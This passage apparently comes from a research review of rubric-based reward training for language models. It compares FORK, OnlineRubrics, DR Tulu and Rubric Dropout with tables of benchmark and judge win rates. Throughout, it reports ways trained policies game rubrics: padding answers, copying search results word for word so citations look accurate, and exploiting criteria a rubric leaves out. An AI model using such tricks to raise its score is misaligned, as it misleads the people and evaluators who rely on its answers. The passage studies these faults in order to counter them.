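In science, FORK with β = 1.25 won 61.5% of comparisons with the original model, against 38.6% for the ordinary rubric reward, and its recall was one point lower. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, it won 67.1% against 16.1%, but recall fell from 64.4% to 58.9%. Improving precision can therefore mean leaving out a noticeable amount of required content.

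The credit calculation also depends on the rubric being complete. If the van rubric doesn't mention deposits, a true and useful sentence about the deposit earns no credit and counts as filler. Ryu and colleagues show that deleting 40% of the sentences from a set of answers, starting with those that FORK considers unnecessary, hardly lowers recall. But recall is measured against the same rubric, so the test can't detect the loss of useful sentences that the rubric's writer forgot to reward.

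### Adding criteria during training

Another approach is to watch what the policy does and write new criteria in response. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give a mathematical reason for it. They compare the training step that a complete rubric would produce with the one that the actual rubric produces, and show that

size of the difference ≤ C × (total weight of the missing criteria, ignoring signs)

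where C depends on the policy. A missing penalty of 4 points contributes as much to this limit as a missing reward of 4 points. The result assumes that the judge is right and that good answers really can be described by a weighted list of criteria.

OnlineRubrics compares eight pairs of answers for each question at every training step. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from an earlier version. A language model looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs of gaming the rubric, and turns them into criteria. OnlineRubrics then merges duplicates and adds about eight new criteria to the rubric for that step.

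Many of the new criteria target the faults described above. One requires that a response avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration". The model is allowed to give new criteria only positive weights, so it has to award points for avoiding a fault rather than subtract points for committing it. The negative weights come from the human experts who wrote some of the original rubrics. A chemistry rubric, for example, subtracts 10 points for proposing a molecule with an impossible structure.

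The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test general helpfulness, and the GPQA-Diamond figures come from separate runs on expert questions in science and mathematics.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
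| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% | 36.6% |
| The same, plus criteria added during training | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

Training on the human-written rubrics alone raised the AlpacaEval score by more than 16 points, but the whole gain disappeared after correcting for response length. With the added criteria, a gain of about two points remained, no larger than the gain with the fixed general criteria. The added criteria had a clearer advantage on the other tests.

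*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2025) used negative criteria in this way to train an 8-billion-parameter research agent. At each training step, GPT-4.1 read all the agent's answers to a question, along with its search results, and wrote both positive and negative criteria. Its instructions were to base negative criteria on active mistakes, not on missing strengths, and never to write a reward and a penalty for the same quality. Negative criteria can catch an agent copying search results word for word to make its citations look accurate.

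In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on a single request for a survey of research on a technique that lets language models look up documents. The rubric began with one criterion, that the response mention the first paper on the technique. Some responses contained Python code instead of a survey, which nobody had foreseen. In a run where new criteria could be added to the rubric, one of them penalised irrelevant code, and such responses became rarer than in a run with only the original criterion.

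In the full system, leaving out the new criteria lowered the average score on research benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. This comparison removes positive and negative criteria together, so it doesn't show what the penalties contributed.

To limit computation, Shao and colleagues keep only the added criteria on which the current answers differ most, and delete any on which they all get the same score. That makes sense for a single step, but it eventually removes penalties that have worked. Once no answer contains Python code, the criterion against it is deleted. If the code comes back, the model that writes the criteria has to detect it again.

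Before training starts, developers can prepare for known tricks for raising the score, so that they don't have to write criteria during training. According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the RIFL system does this by adding the same negative criteria to every rubric, but writing them takes extra work. *Rubric Dropout* leaves the rubric unchanged and scores a random selection of its criteria each time, so that the policy can't depend on any one of them. It still doesn't penalise faults that the rubric leaves out.

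### How much depends on the judge's instructions

OnlineRubrics performed much better in its original experiments than when Ryu and colleagues used it on medical questions. In the original experiments, by Rezaei and colleagues, the trained model beat the original model on 68.2% of general questions, compared with 62.2% after training on human-written rubrics alone. On the medical questions, the trained model won only 10.6%, with answers averaging 8,736 characters. The questions, rubrics, judges and instructions for choosing a winner all differed. Rezaei and colleagues ask the judge to consider depth and level of detail, among other qualities, and not to let length influence it. The instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues penalise padding and count errors.

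Ryu and colleagues checked the effect of the instructions by repeating some medical comparisons with the instructions used by Rezaei and colleagues. The table also includes a variant in which a language model writes criteria for judging each sentence. It writes them before training starts, by comparing answers from the original model with answers from a model trained on the ordinary rubric reward.

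| Training reward | Wins, first instructions | Wins, second instructions | HealthBench wins, second instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.4% | 80.8% | 89.4% |
| Direct verdict on each sentence | 44.0% | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Sentence criteria written before training | 20.7% | 88.6% | 80.3% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 68.0% | 84.8% | 88.6% |

The new instructions raise every win rate and nearly erase FORK's lead over the simpler methods. FORK with β = 1.25 narrowly comes first on the medical test questions, with 89.3%, while the overall preference reward does best on HealthBench. The variant with sentence criteria written before training goes from losing about four comparisons in five to winning almost nine in ten, though its answers are the same. Ryu and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison for the ordinary rubric reward or for raised weights, so it is unknown whether those models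 would still lose so heavily.

The effect of training also depends on the subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges working without a rubric compared answers from a model given ordinary rubric training with answers from the original model in four subject areas.

| Area | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers the original | GPT-5.6-luna prefers the original |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
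| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Medicine is the only subject in which both judges prefer the original model. In writing, both overwhelmingly prefer the trained model, and in science they give nearly opposite results. So a finding that rubric training makes answers worse may hold for one subject and one judge but not for others.

No humans judged the finished answers in these comparisons. Human experts checked how well Mahmoud and colleagues' panel applied individual criteria, but not whether they agreed with its preference for the original model. The trained models were also small, at 4 to 32 billion parameters. A more capable model may know more facts and so make fewer errors in a long answer, or it may be better at finding whatever the rubric fails to penalise.
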